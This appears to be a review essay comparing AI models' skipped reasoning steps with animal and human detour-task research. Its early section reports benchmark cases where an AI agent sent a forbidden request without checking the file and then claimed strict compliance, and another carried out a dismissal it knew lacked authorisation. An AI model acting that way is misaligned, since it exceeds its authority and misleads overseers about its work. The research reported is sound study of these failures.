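# Do language models skip necessary reasoning steps? Evidence from detour problems, model behaviour and training

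## Detour problems and skipped reasoning steps

A detour problem is one whose solution requires a move that leads away from the goal or undoes progress. Psychologists have given animals such problems for more than a century. In the simplest version, a barrier stands between the animal and something it wants. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Wolfgang Köhler described a dog that ran round a wire fence at once when food landed well beyond it, but kept pushing its nose against the wire when the food lay just on the other side.

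Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, fail on some similar questions. One such question spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home.

The dog and the model both gave the direct response, the move or answer that the visible goal or most salient cue invites (psychologists call it prepotent). Ignorance explains neither failure well. The dog had already run round that fence, and Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that models which had failed on questions of this type could often supply the missing fact once the researchers removed the original framing. Do language models skip necessary steps systematically,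 as the dog did at close range, or only occasionally, as any solver does? If they do so systematically, which parts of their training cause it? The comparison concerns only behaviour, since a dog and a language model need not share a mechanism. The animal findings are useful mainly because they suggest when to expect models to fail.

### What counts as a necessary step

A step is necessary if skipping it makes the result wrong, unchecked or unauthorised more often. Necessity is judged over many runs of a task, so a driver who changes lanes safely without looking in the mirror has still skipped a necessary step. A check, or verification, is a step that tests a result or a condition before the solver relies on it. An omission is a necessary step that the solver did not carry out. A step that the solver carried out but did not write down is not an omission.

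Some necessary steps establish something the answer depends on, for example, that the car must be at the car wash. Skipping such a step usually makes the answer wrong, which lowers an ordinary accuracy score.

Skipped checks are harder to detect from outside, because most checks pass. If a clerk adds columns of figures correctly 95 times in 100 and never re-adds them, a manager who sees only a few totals will struggle to tell this clerk from a careful one. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of 65 simulated office tasks, in which an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email) must follow a company handbook. In one task, the handbook forbade sending an insurer any request based on laboratory results more than six months old. The results on file were one day too old, and their date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request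 without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

Other steps are necessary because safety or authority requires them, whatever the quality of the outcome. In another of these tasks, only two named people could authorise an involuntary dismissal, and an executive who was neither of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that the researchers examined. In one trial it searched for written authorisation from the two people, found none and went ahead. The model checked for authorisation but acted without it. The handbook required it to hold the dismissal and escalate the matter instead, whether or not the employee deserved to be dismissed.

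The definition excludes some similar-looking failures, such as misreading the result of a check. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 item and retrieved the facts showing that a junior analyst had approved his own expense. Then, in its reasoning, it mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item. This kind of error may do as much damage as skipping the check, but making models check more often would not prevent it.

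Researchers who label reasoning steps for training often use narrower tests of necessity. Under the annotation instructions in *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for making reasoning more efficient, an extra verification is redundant if the reasoning was already correct, and necessary if it finds an error or adds essential justification. These labels rely on hindsight, because a solver can't know before a check whether it will pass, and so couldn't drop every redundant check without also dropping the useful ones. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) instead has a judge read a correct solution with one step removed and score, from 0 to 1, how much the removal damages the remaining argument for the correct answer. This works well for steps that the answer depends on, but it would probably give a low score to a check that passed or a request for permission, since the answer stands without either.

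### Why a short answer need not contain an omission

The sum 2 + 3 × 3 equals 11, but a solver who works strictly from left to right gets 15. A model that replies "11" with no working may well have done the multiplication internally. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for such unwritten products inside a small model, Llama 3.2-3B. A model of this type passes its input through a stack of layers before producing each token (a word or part of one), and the logit lens translates the state after each layer into the token it most favours. Across 4,401 short sums that the model answered correctly, the intermediate value was the most favoured token at some layer in 2,799, or 63.6%. The result doesn't show whether the value was absent in the remaining third, because it can be present in a form that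 the lens does not pick up.

Finding a value inside a model does not prove that the model computed it, or used it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed that every word he varied in a prompt, even an irrelevant colour, left a trace at the point where the answer begins, so a "computed" value may be a residue of the question. His stronger test replaces the part of the internal state that carries the value and watches the answer. One prompt asked for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without naming the country. Swapping in the internal code for another country changed the answer to match, at a rate 79 percentage points above that for a random replacement. At the last token of the prompt, by contrast, the country was still readable but replacing the whole state changed nothing. Unwritten steps can therefore be real steps, though it takes an intervention to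 show it. (Written steps can be idle too, and researchers have separate tests for that.)

This solver may also not have needed the multiplication. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's handling of simple sums to mental arithmetic, in which people recall a familiar result without consciously working it out. If a model has seen 2 + 3 × 3 often enough to recall the answer, 11, directly, it doesn't need to calculate 3 × 3 first.

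Whether a step is necessary thus depends on who is solving the problem, and training can make a necessary step unnecessary. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained a model on full solutions to algebra-like puzzles and then told it to use one step fewer. Only 8% of its shortened solutions reached the right answer. The researchers added the correct ones to the training data and repeated the cycle. Eventually, over 90% of the shortened solutions were correct. A model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 2.43 steps on familiar puzzles, down from 3.19, with accuracy still at 99.8%.

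Written reasoning can still be necessary. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models that wrote little or no reasoning added very well but multiplied and divided very poorly, and that the ones that did better wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. But in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) found that reasoning past a "sweet spot" could lower the model's performance, and that the model tended to return to formulations it had already explored. Token or step counts are therefore weak evidence of skipped steps unless we know which steps the task and the solver require.

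### How developers make a reasoning model

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among its examples.

Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a worked solution, but pretraining teaches it to match the text whether or not the text leaves out an obvious step. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked solutions, and it learns to imitate complete step-by-step answers from people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model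 writes its own attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

DeepSeek's developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text in mixed languages, and that a round of fine-tuning beforehand fixed these problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. It also reviews a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Some evidence suggests that it mostly raises the probability of solutions the earlier model would have found anyway, given enough attempts. Other studies find that it produces new solutions, provided that fine-tuning has first supplied the basic skills. On either view, reinforcement learning cannot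 strengthen a check that never appears in any attempt.

The behaviour that training strengthens depends on the score. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or result passes a test. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. A length penalty lowers the reward as the chain of thought grows longer.

*PRISM* (2026) uses a model as an auditor to score each reasoning step, though the scores guide reasoning during answering and are not a training reward. The auditor gives +1 to each sound step, −1 to each wrong step and every step that depends on it, and 0 to each correct step that does not advance the solution. A check that finds no error could easily score 0, so scoring steps does not by itself guarantee credit for checking.

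People skip steps to save time and effort. Liu and colleagues point out that a model has no such motive of its own, which is why they had to train theirs to skip steps. If models do prefer to skip steps, the preference most likely comes from the text they learned from and the rewards used in later training.

### Telling a preference from occasional error

A single wrong answer has many possible explanations, so it helps to ask the question repeatedly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answer. When instructed to set out the situation and the task before concluding, the same model answered correctly in 85% of trials. This is only one question and one model, but repeated failure by a solver that can do better is the right pattern to look for. Detour researchers reason in the same way.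 Many species go round an opaque barrier efficiently but bump into a transparent one of the same shape, which Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, read as a mismatch between knowing the route and acting on it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a general measure of consistency. They sample a model's answers to each question many times and split the error into a consistent part, bias, and a scattered part, variance:

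error = bias² + variance

The share of variance in total error is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) exposes a serious weakness in using this measure for omissions, which is that it counts practically all of the error as variance whenever the most common answer is correct. A model that is right eight times in nine scores 1.0, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125. An agent that skipped the same check in one run out of nine, always with the same bad result, would therefore look purely erratic. The share of failures that are the direct response is more informative, because random slips should produce a variety of errors, while a preference for skipping should produce the direct response repeatedly.

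A model may correctly answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is its usual answer to such questions. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by pairing each question with a near-identical one that lacks the hidden requirement, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. If p₁ is the probability of "drive" when the car is needed and p₂ the probability when it is not, their score is p₁ − p₂. A model that always says "drive" would answer the original question correctly every time but score zero. On 100 such pairs, covering many everyday choices, all ten models they tested applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. This is evidence against a general preference for the easy answer. Requirements like the car's presence were the exception, and models still missed those frequently.

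Even paired answers are not enough to show whether a model carried out a check or authorisation, so the evidence has to come from a record of what it did. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four models written business procedures and counted a correct answer as grounded only if the model had called at least half of the tools that the procedure required. In the domain of verifying business customers, each model reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without using any of the prescribed verification tools. The criterion is lenient because it considers only which tools a model called, not their order or whether the model used the results.

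If a model skips steps because it prefers a shortcut, it should also skip them more often when the shortcut is more tempting. Köhler's dog failed to take the detour when the food was near. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in three versions each, and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the misleading cue grew weaker. Ignorance of the requirement would not by itself explain this pattern. To find the source of a preference, though, researchers have to train copies of one model, changing only the reward, and count how often each copy skips steps.

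## Animals and infants at a transparent barrier

Early in the twentieth century, Leonard Hobhouse tested dogs that could see their owner through a window but could reach him only through the door of the house. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, blocked the shortest path of chickens and fish with wire or glass. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, both men thought a successful detour showed that an animal was guided by more than innate responses, since those alone would lead it straight toward what it saw.

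Köhler wanted to know whether the animal worked out its route before it moved, so the obstacle, the goal and every possible way round had to be visible from the start. He complained that Thorndike had shut cats and dogs in cages whose opening mechanisms they mostly could not see. The chimpanzees in *The Mentality of Apes* went round ordinary obstructions so readily that Köhler learned little about them from the test. A girl of fifteen months, who had been walking for only a few weeks, first pushed against the partition between her and an attractive object. Then she looked along the blind alley she was standing in, laughed, and trotted round. Hens did much worse. They rushed back and forth at a wire fence even when they knew most of the way round it, and they managed only detours that did not begin by leading away from the food.

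A hen that zigzags in front of a fence may reach the end of it by accident. Köhler thought an observer could recognise such cases because the animal made a string of separate movements, whereas one that had solved the problem moved in a single unbroken run, often after a sudden stop or turn. This method depends a good deal on the observer's judgement. Some later researchers have instead offered animals several routes, only some of which lead to the goal, so that animals succeed by luck less often.

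### What counts as an error

Kabadayi and colleagues counted at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. Researchers now often use a transparent cylinder, open at both ends, with food in the middle. Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and Range (2015), in *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control*, gave this test to wolves and dogs raised under the same conditions. Each animal first practised taking food from an opaque cylinder until it did so correctly in four of five consecutive trials. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder of the same size. A trial counted as an error if the animal touched the outside with its snout or paw before finding the food, even if it quickly went to the open end afterwards.

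The same animals also faced a V-shaped wire fence with food inside the angle. The researchers scored this task by time rather than by errors, measuring how long each animal took to reach the food and how long it stayed within 30 centimetres of the stretch of fence in front of it. The fence score therefore reflects how long the direct response lasted, whereas the cylinder score reflects whether it came first. An animal that bumps into the barrier but gives up quickly would score poorly on the cylinder and well on the fence.

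Adele Diamond adapted a transparent-barrier task for infants that Moll and Kuypers had published in 1977. The infant sees a toy inside a clear box with one open side and must reach through the opening rather than straight at the toy. In *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology*, Diamond (2025) recalls that even seven-month-olds could get the toy if they were looking through the opening as they reached. When the opening was at the side, they had to lean far over to do this. At about nine months, infants who sat up again before reaching usually failed. Many stayed leaning over and reached with the arm farther from the opening, which looked so uncomfortable that the researchers named it "the awkward reach". Diamond considers this brilliant problem-solving. Failed reaches at this age may therefore have as much to do with difficulty coordinating looking and reaching as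 with a lack of self-restraint.

### Visible goals and near goals

Researchers isolate the effect of seeing the goal by changing how transparent a barrier is while keeping its shape the same. Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, put mice in a shallow tank of water with a platform they could climb onto. Once the mice had learned to swim straight to the platform, the researchers placed a V-shaped acrylic barrier in the way. The barrier was clear for 11 mice, had white stripes for 11, and was completely white for 12. The clear barrier was the hardest to get round. The mice had lived in clear plastic cages, so see-through walls were not entirely new to them.

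The review by Kabadayi and colleagues lists similar results for cats, dogs, chickens and human infants, with one exception, a study by Osthaus and colleagues. Smaller differences in visibility also affect performance. Chickens did better at a fence with horizontal bars than at one with vertical bars, probably because a moving bird sees more of the food between vertical bars. Raven chicks younger than about ten weeks did better with an opaque barrier than with a transparent one, and better with a fence than with a fully transparent barrier.

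A near goal, like a visible one, makes a detour harder. Köhler blamed his dog's failure at the fence on "the very nearness" of the food, and suspected that its smell helped hold her there. Later experimenters found that chickens, toads, long-tailed macaques and human infants made detours more easily when the goal was farther away. The usual explanation is that a closer goal attracts more strongly.

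But distance is hard to separate from direction. Suppose a dog must run 3 metres sideways to clear the end of a fence. If the food is 10 metres straight ahead, the run takes the dog only slightly farther from it, from 10 metres to about 10.4 metres. If the food is half a metre ahead, the same run takes the dog from 0.5 metres to about 3 metres away. Moving the food closer therefore also makes the detour lead sharply away from the goal, and Köhler's hens failed at detours of that kind.

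### Turning away without any glass

Animals rarely meet transparent barriers in nature, so tasks without them are a useful comparison. Davis and Leary (1968) threaded a ring-shaped sweet onto a wire with several right-angled bends and gave it to monkeys and other primates. To get the sweet off the end, the animals sometimes had to push it away from themselves, which they seldom did at first. Two-year-old children had the same initial trouble with a similar task, while older children had none.

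Four chimpanzees and three capuchin monkeys used a joystick to steer a cursor through 192 on-screen mazes with up to five junctions each. At some junctions, the correct path first led away from the goal, or the wrong path stopped just short of it. The capuchins chose wrongly at 54% of these junctions and 24% of the others. The chimpanzees chose wrongly at 13% and 14%, respectively, usually by going straight past the correct turn. The difference may not be due to species, because the chimpanzees had already solved many mazes, some with more junctions than these, while the capuchins had practised only on a simple H-shaped layout.

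Practice seems to help. The six capuchins that Pan (2011) tested on 192 mazes were also less likely at first to choose correctly when the route required a detour. Three of them then repeated the mazes until their scores stopped improving. In a later test, all six chose correctly as often on new mazes as on familiar ones, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a list of turns. The walls of these mazes were in plain view, so a monkey that at first steered towards the goal and into a dead end could not have mistaken the wall for empty space.

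### Knowing the way round and not taking it

The usual interpretation of the cylinder task depends on the training with the opaque version. An animal that has passed this training knows it can reach the food from the ends. If it then bumps into the clear cylinder, psychologists conclude that it still knows the route but has failed to hold back from going straight for the food. Inhibition, or inhibitory control, is their term for the ability to hold back.

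Diamond makes the same argument about infants, and has evidence from a second task, called A-not-B. An infant finds a toy at place A twice, then watches someone hide it at place B. Infants of about eight months often reach for A again. Occasionally an infant looks at B while reaching for A. Infants also make this error, though less often, when the covers are transparent and the toy stays visible, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In Diamond's view, children develop partly by learning to stop responses that prevent them from using what they already know.

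The argument from the cylinder has a gap, however, because replacing an opaque object with a clear one does more than reveal the food. The clear object also looks different, so the animal has to recognise that the old solution still applies. Wallis and colleagues separated these two demands in marmoset monkeys. Those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the underside of the front of the brain, did badly at a transparent box but overcame the problem after long training with an opaque one. Those with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, at its side, had trouble applying what they had learned on the opaque box to the clear one. An animal that bumps into the cylinder may have either difficulty. It may also not know that clear plastic is solid, which is why Kabadayi and colleagues want animals to have ample experience of transparent objects before the test.

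Success is also ambiguous, because getting round a barrier is weak evidence of having planned the route. In one version of the task, chicks saw a goal behind a barrier, then had to turn away from it and enter one of four compartments, two of which led to it. Robots with no map and no stored position of the goal later faced the same layout, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment. The robots' success doesn't show how the chicks solved the task.

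### A comparison of 36 species

If detour tasks measure inhibition, they should show which animals have the most of it. MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species (29 mammals and seven birds) on the cylinder task and an A-not-B task. Great apes did best on the cylinder task. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' success, while social group size predicted little. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better.

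Evidence against the link with brain size soon appeared. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds matched the apes' cylinder scores with far smaller brains. Neuron number may not explain performance better than brain volume does. These birds' neurons are densely packed, but parrots have similarly high numbers of neurons in the corresponding part of the brain and did poorly.

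The parrots failed the cylinder task even though, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) points out, parrots are among the best animals, along with great apes and crows, at passing up a small reward now for a larger one later. Waiting for the larger reward is self-control in the everyday sense and involves a choice between two rewards, whereas the cylinder only requires the animal to stop a useless movement. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) praises the data that MacLean and colleagues gathered but says their conclusion offers no insight into how self-control evolved.

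*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) re-examines the A-not-B data and finds that only monkeys and apes chose correctly more often than chance. It concludes that self-control is unique to them. However, the comparison includes 14 species of monkeys and apes but only three bird species and one rodent species. With so few species, a failure to beat chance is weak evidence about birds or rodents in general. The crows' success at the cylinder is another reason for caution.

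### Hull's account of learning

Clark Hull, an American psychologist of the behaviourist school, explained detours without supposing that the animal knows the route and holds itself back. In his account each path has a strength, and the animal takes the stronger one. At first the direct path wins. Every failed attempt and every bump against the barrier weakens it, until the indirect path is the stronger of the two. In simplified form, if D is the initial strength of the direct path, I that of the indirect path, and k the strength that each failure removes, the animal takes the detour after n failures once

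D − kn < I

For example, with D = 10, I = 6 and k = 1, it goes round after the fifth bump. A closer or more visible goal can be represented by a larger D, which means more bumps before the detour.

Most studies that tested animals repeatedly found improvement over trials, as Hull would expect. However, some animals improve abruptly after their first success, and others do well from the first trial, before any failure could have weakened the direct response. Hull's account can accommodate success on the first trial only by assuming that the indirect path was already stronger, which explains rather little. Regolin and colleagues suggested that sudden improvement in chicks comes from getting over the stress of an unfamiliar place.

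Animals can also learn to take a detour out of habit. Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour about 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. In the fence experiment by Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, four of the 16 wolves still went the long way round on the second trial, although doors in the fence now stood open in front of the food. Taking the detour therefore doesn't always mean resisting the direct path, because the detour may be the response that the animal would have to resist.

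Average scores over many trials are harder to interpret because animals can improve with practice. Song sparrows and parrots have reached perfect accuracy on detour tasks this way, whereas practice helps little or not at all in standard tests of inhibition, such as stopping a movement at a signal. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that after enough trials the visible food no longer attracts the animal strongly. If so, it may be that only early trials measure the animal's ability to hold back, while later ones measure what it has learned.

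### What do detour tasks measure?

If inhibition is a lasting trait and both the cylinder and the barrier measure it, an individual that does well at one should do well at the other. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, tested this on 81 young pheasants. The birds had hatched in incubators and grown up in the same conditions, so none had an unusual history with glass. Each bird had four trials with an opaque version of one task and three with a transparent version, then repeated the sequence with the other task. The researchers counted pecks at the clear surface and timed how long each bird took to get a mealworm.

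As a group, the pheasants behaved as the inhibition interpretation predicts, pecking more and taking longer when the apparatus was transparent. But individual birds' scores barely agreed across tasks. The correlation was 0.12 for pecks and 0.18 for time, on a scale where 1 means the birds rank identically on two tasks and 0 means no relation. Neither value differed reliably from zero, though by a second statistic the birds' times were moderately consistent. These comparisons used only the first transparent trial of each task, and a single trial is a noisy measure, so they could have missed an underlying trait.

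Experience made a clearer difference. Birds that had already done one task pecked less and reached the worm sooner on their first transparent trial of the other task. Van Horik and colleagues infer that the birds had learned about transparent obstacles in general. That is plausible, but the experienced birds were also quicker to take a worm lying freely in front of the apparatus, so some of their advantage may have come from being more at ease in the test arena. They also had more practice at going round obstacles, including opaque ones.

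The researchers also tested persistence by giving every bird a minute with mealworms sealed under a clear dish, with no way around it. Birds that pecked more at the dish also pecked more at the clear cylinder or barrier. The average number of pecks at the dish fell from 50 to 14 on a second attempt that day, much as one would expect from Hull's account. Birds with a more varied diet made more errors, the reverse of what MacLean and colleagues had found in primates.

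Some infant studies may also be measuring persistence. In *Direct touches to clear barriers* (2012), infants of nine and eleven months saw a toy sealed in a clear box and touched the box where the toy was. The younger infants touched it more on the second of two 30-second trials. The study treats these touches as a sign of weak inhibition, but the sealed toy closely resembles the sealed mealworms that van Horik and colleagues used to measure persistence. Neither task offers a way around the barrier, so a subject that keeps trying has no better response available.

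In other animals, too, the result depends on the apparatus. *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* (2017) reached this conclusion using tests that included a clear box and a row of transparent cups. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested whether wolves, which hunt together, or dogs, which people have bred for tameness, have better inhibition. At the fence, the wolves reached the food in 22 seconds on average on the first trial, compared with 34 for the dogs, and spent about half as long pressed against the wire. At the cylinder, however, the wolves did significantly worse than the dogs. If the researchers had used only one of these tasks, their choice of task would have determined which hypothesis the results supported.

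Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests often lack validity (measuring what researchers intend) and reliability (giving consistent results). The cylinder and its variants were the most common test in their sample, at 31.3%, and other detour tasks made up a further 17.6%. They leave open whether inhibition is one ability or several. If it is several, a low correlation between two tasks could mean that each measures a different ability quite well.

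The doubts about validity matter most for rankings of individuals and species. They matter much less for the effect of visibility, because that effect comes from comparing the same kind of animal at a clear barrier and an opaque one. Every pheasant in a flock could peck more at clear plastic than at opaque plastic, even if the birds' rank order changed from task to task with their persistence and experience. The cause of the extra pecks is less certain. Unfamiliarity with transparent things probably explains some of them, but it can't explain why the capuchins, which could see every wall of the maze, went wrong more than twice as often where the correct path led away from the goal or the wrong one ended close to it.

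## Adults on puzzles that require undoing progress

Adults have trouble with detour problems too, even when they know all the rules and there is no transparent barrier. The best-studied example is a river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must all cross the river in a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. Cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank, unless that bank has no missionaries. Many experiments use the same puzzle with hobbits and orcs.

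The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. In the table, M is a missionary and C a cannibal.

| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards | People on far bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC over | MMMC | CC | 2 |
| 2 | C back | MMMCC | C | 1 |
| 3 | CC over | MMM | CCC | 3 |
| 4 | C back | MMMC | CC | 2 |
| 5 | MM over | MC | MMCC | 4 |
| 6 | MC back | MMCC | MC | 2 |
| 7 | MM over | CC | MMMC | 4 |
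| 8 | C back | CCC | MMM | 3 |
| 9 | CC over | C | MMMCC | 5 |
| 10 | C back | CC | MMMC | 4 |
| 11 | CC over | none | MMMCCC | 6 |

Someone has to row the boat back, so every return trip reduces the number of people on the far bank. The sixth crossing is the only return trip that carries two people, and it reduces the number on the far bank from four to two. If the cannibals were harmless, nine crossings would be enough, with two people in the boat on each of the five trips over and one on each of the four trips back. That route is unsafe because of the cannibals. In the 11-crossing solution, six full boats carry 12 people over, so the five return trips have to bring back six, and one of them has to carry two.

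Backtracking means returning to an earlier state in order to take another path. The sixth crossing produces a new arrangement, so it is not backtracking, and it looks like backtracking only to someone who measures progress by counting the people across. Solvers cannot avoid this crossing, because the puzzle has some choice of moves at the beginning and end but only one way through the middle.

There are five ways to load the boat at this point. Three of them get a missionary eaten, and sending both missionaries back reverses the previous crossing. The only other option is to send back one missionary and one cannibal. Both legal moves return two people, so a solver who insists on returning only one has no legal move.

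### Where solvers stall

James Greeno and John Thomas each published experiments on this puzzle in 1974, in which people got stuck mainly just before the third and sixth crossings. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, found the same pattern with a version in which students clicked on pictures of hobbits and orcs. The students returned to these two positions more often than to the others, and broke the rules there more often. Across the three experiments, 25 of 247 students failed to finish within the 20 minutes allowed, although the puzzle needs only 11 moves.

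The third crossing sends two cannibals to join the one already across. One cannibal then rows back, and two missionaries can join the two cannibals who remain. A solver who imagines only the result of the third crossing sees three cannibals on the far bank, where no missionary could safely land, and may take it for a dead end. A slightly greater lookahead depth, the number of moves ahead that a solver evaluates before choosing, would remove this difficulty. Looking one move ahead doesn't help at the sixth crossing either, because the correct move leaves fewer people on the far bank. Thomas attributed the difficulty there to the move feeling more like retreating than advancing.

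Psychologists have tried to model these difficulties with means-ends analysis, a strategy in which the solver picks the move that most reduces the difference between the present situation and the goal. In this puzzle, that means taking as many people across as possible and bringing back as few as possible. Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, proposed that solvers also use a balance strategy, which keeps equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each bank so that nobody gets eaten. In their model, solvers have not reconciled the two strategies and apply one or the other at random.

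The small puzzle is hard in two places because each strategy, used alone, gives the wrong move at one of them. Before the sixth crossing the banks are balanced, and sending back a missionary and a cannibal keeps them balanced, so the balance strategy gives this correct move while means-ends analysis rejects it. Before the third crossing the near bank has three missionaries and two cannibals. Means-ends analysis correctly sends two cannibals across, but the balance strategy would send the unpaired missionary. That move is legal, but it leads to an arrangement that a different opening move would have reached after a single crossing.

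Simon and Reed (1976), in *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, had already fitted a computer simulation to people's moves to explain why a hint helped and why people did better on a second attempt. In their account, solvers start by balancing and later shift towards means-ends analysis, and both the hint and the earlier success make this shift happen sooner. Schmalhofer and Polson's model adds a rule that usually rejects any move that reverses the last one. Its predictions fitted people's behaviour on three puzzles of different shapes, more than earlier models had fitted. However, a model with 11 rules and six adjustable probabilities has considerable flexibility to fit data.

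Where people get stuck is well established, but why they get stuck is less so. An earlier model, presented in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, 1977), accounted for the standard puzzle. It could account for a larger one, with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat for three, only with assumptions added just for that purpose.

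### Finding the path and checking the rules

Jeffries and colleagues also gave people four versions of the puzzle with the same structure but different cover stories. They found, independently of their model, that people needed the same number of legal moves in all four versions but made very different numbers of illegal moves, so finding a solution and obeying the rules are evidently separate difficulties. According to Knowles and Delaney's account of the data, illegal moves made up about 15% of all moves in the easiest version and 33% in the hardest.

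In the model, a solver who thinks of an illegal move makes it unless two things happen. The solver must check the move against the rules, and the check must give the right answer. If the probability of checking is *a* and the probability that a check catches the violation is *b*, then

probability of making the illegal move = 1 − *ab*

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, a solver would go ahead with 28% of the illegal moves that came to mind. Most of these errors would be skipped checks (20% of cases) rather than checks done wrongly (8%). In the model, these rates apply only to violations that are hard to notice, where the cannibals outnumber the missionaries by one on the bank that the boat has left. The model's assumption is that people always catch other violations.

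Jeffries and colleagues blamed illegal moves mainly on limited mental resources. They argued that a solver busy working out the next position forgets to check it, or checks it badly. Knowles and Delaney tested this explanation by measuring students' working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Among 172 students who solved the puzzle under ordinary conditions, the correlation between working memory and illegal moves was −0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. The analysis left out students who ran out of time, so if they had the weakest memories, the true correlation is stronger. Even so, limited working memory does not seem to be the main reason solvers forget to check.

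### The disc that has to leave its place

The Tower of Hanoi produces a similar conflict with fewer rules. Discs of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the solver moves one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose the large disc is on the left peg, the medium disc on the middle peg and the small disc on the right peg, and the goal is to stack all three on the right. Only the small disc is already on the correct peg, but it has to be moved off so that the large disc can go at the bottom of the stack. The shortest solution takes five moves and begins with that one.

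Psychologists call this a goal–subgoal conflict. The final goal favours leaving the small disc alone, but the subgoal of getting the large disc to the right peg requires moving the small one. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman (1995) found that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did worse on Tower of Hanoi problems than healthy volunteers. They attributed the difference to trouble seeing or resolving this conflict, not to a general inability to plan. The conflict may account for a smaller share of healthy adults' errors than of patients', since healthy adults also have to keep track of a long sequence of moves.

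Subgoals can also help people make moves that seem to undo progress. Someone who has decided to clear the right peg will regard removing the small disc as progress. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. In one of the paper's simulations, a program searching a grid outwards from the start examined 49 squares before it found the goal, but only 26 when it had one well-placed stop on the way. The paper's model reproduced some earlier findings about human route planning, such as people's faster responses to places that connect two regions of a network. It did not reproduce the finding that people judged such places to be the best sites for a bus stop, even though stopping there would not have reduced the model's search.

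The Tower of Hanoi breaks down into smaller towers, so a solver can work out subgoals in advance. Schmalhofer and Polson point out that river-crossing puzzles have no such regularity, which makes it unlikely that anyone plans many moves ahead. This may be why simple preferences about the next move matter so much in those puzzles.

### Refusing a shorter route that goes back

People who avoid the sixth crossing in the river-crossing puzzle may believe that it leads nowhere. In *Doubling-Back Aversion* (2025), Kristine Cho and Clayton Critcher studied what people do when they can see that going back would be quicker. Across four studies with a total of 2,524 adults in the United States, many refused the quicker route if it meant undoing their progress.

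In a virtual reality study, participants thought they were walking to their next experiment. They followed what looked like the only path until they reached a map showing a long route and a short one. For some participants, the short route meant retracing their steps to a shortcut they had not seen. About 57% of this group took the long route rather than turn back, Cho said in *The Cost of Efficiency*, a podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science.

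Another study kept the choice the same and changed its description. Participants had to think of 40 words beginning with G. After ten words, the researchers offered them the chance to switch to T, which begins more English words. Anyone who switched had to think of 30 words beginning with T. About 75% of participants switched when told they could do the rest of the task with T, compared with only about 25% when told they would be throwing out their work so far and starting a new task of 30 words. The size of the difference surprised Critcher so much that he suspected a coding mistake, but repeated checks of the data found none.

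The second description deleted the ten words already done and raised the share of the task still to do from 75% to 100%. Cho and Critcher separated these two changes and found that each contributed independently to the aversion.

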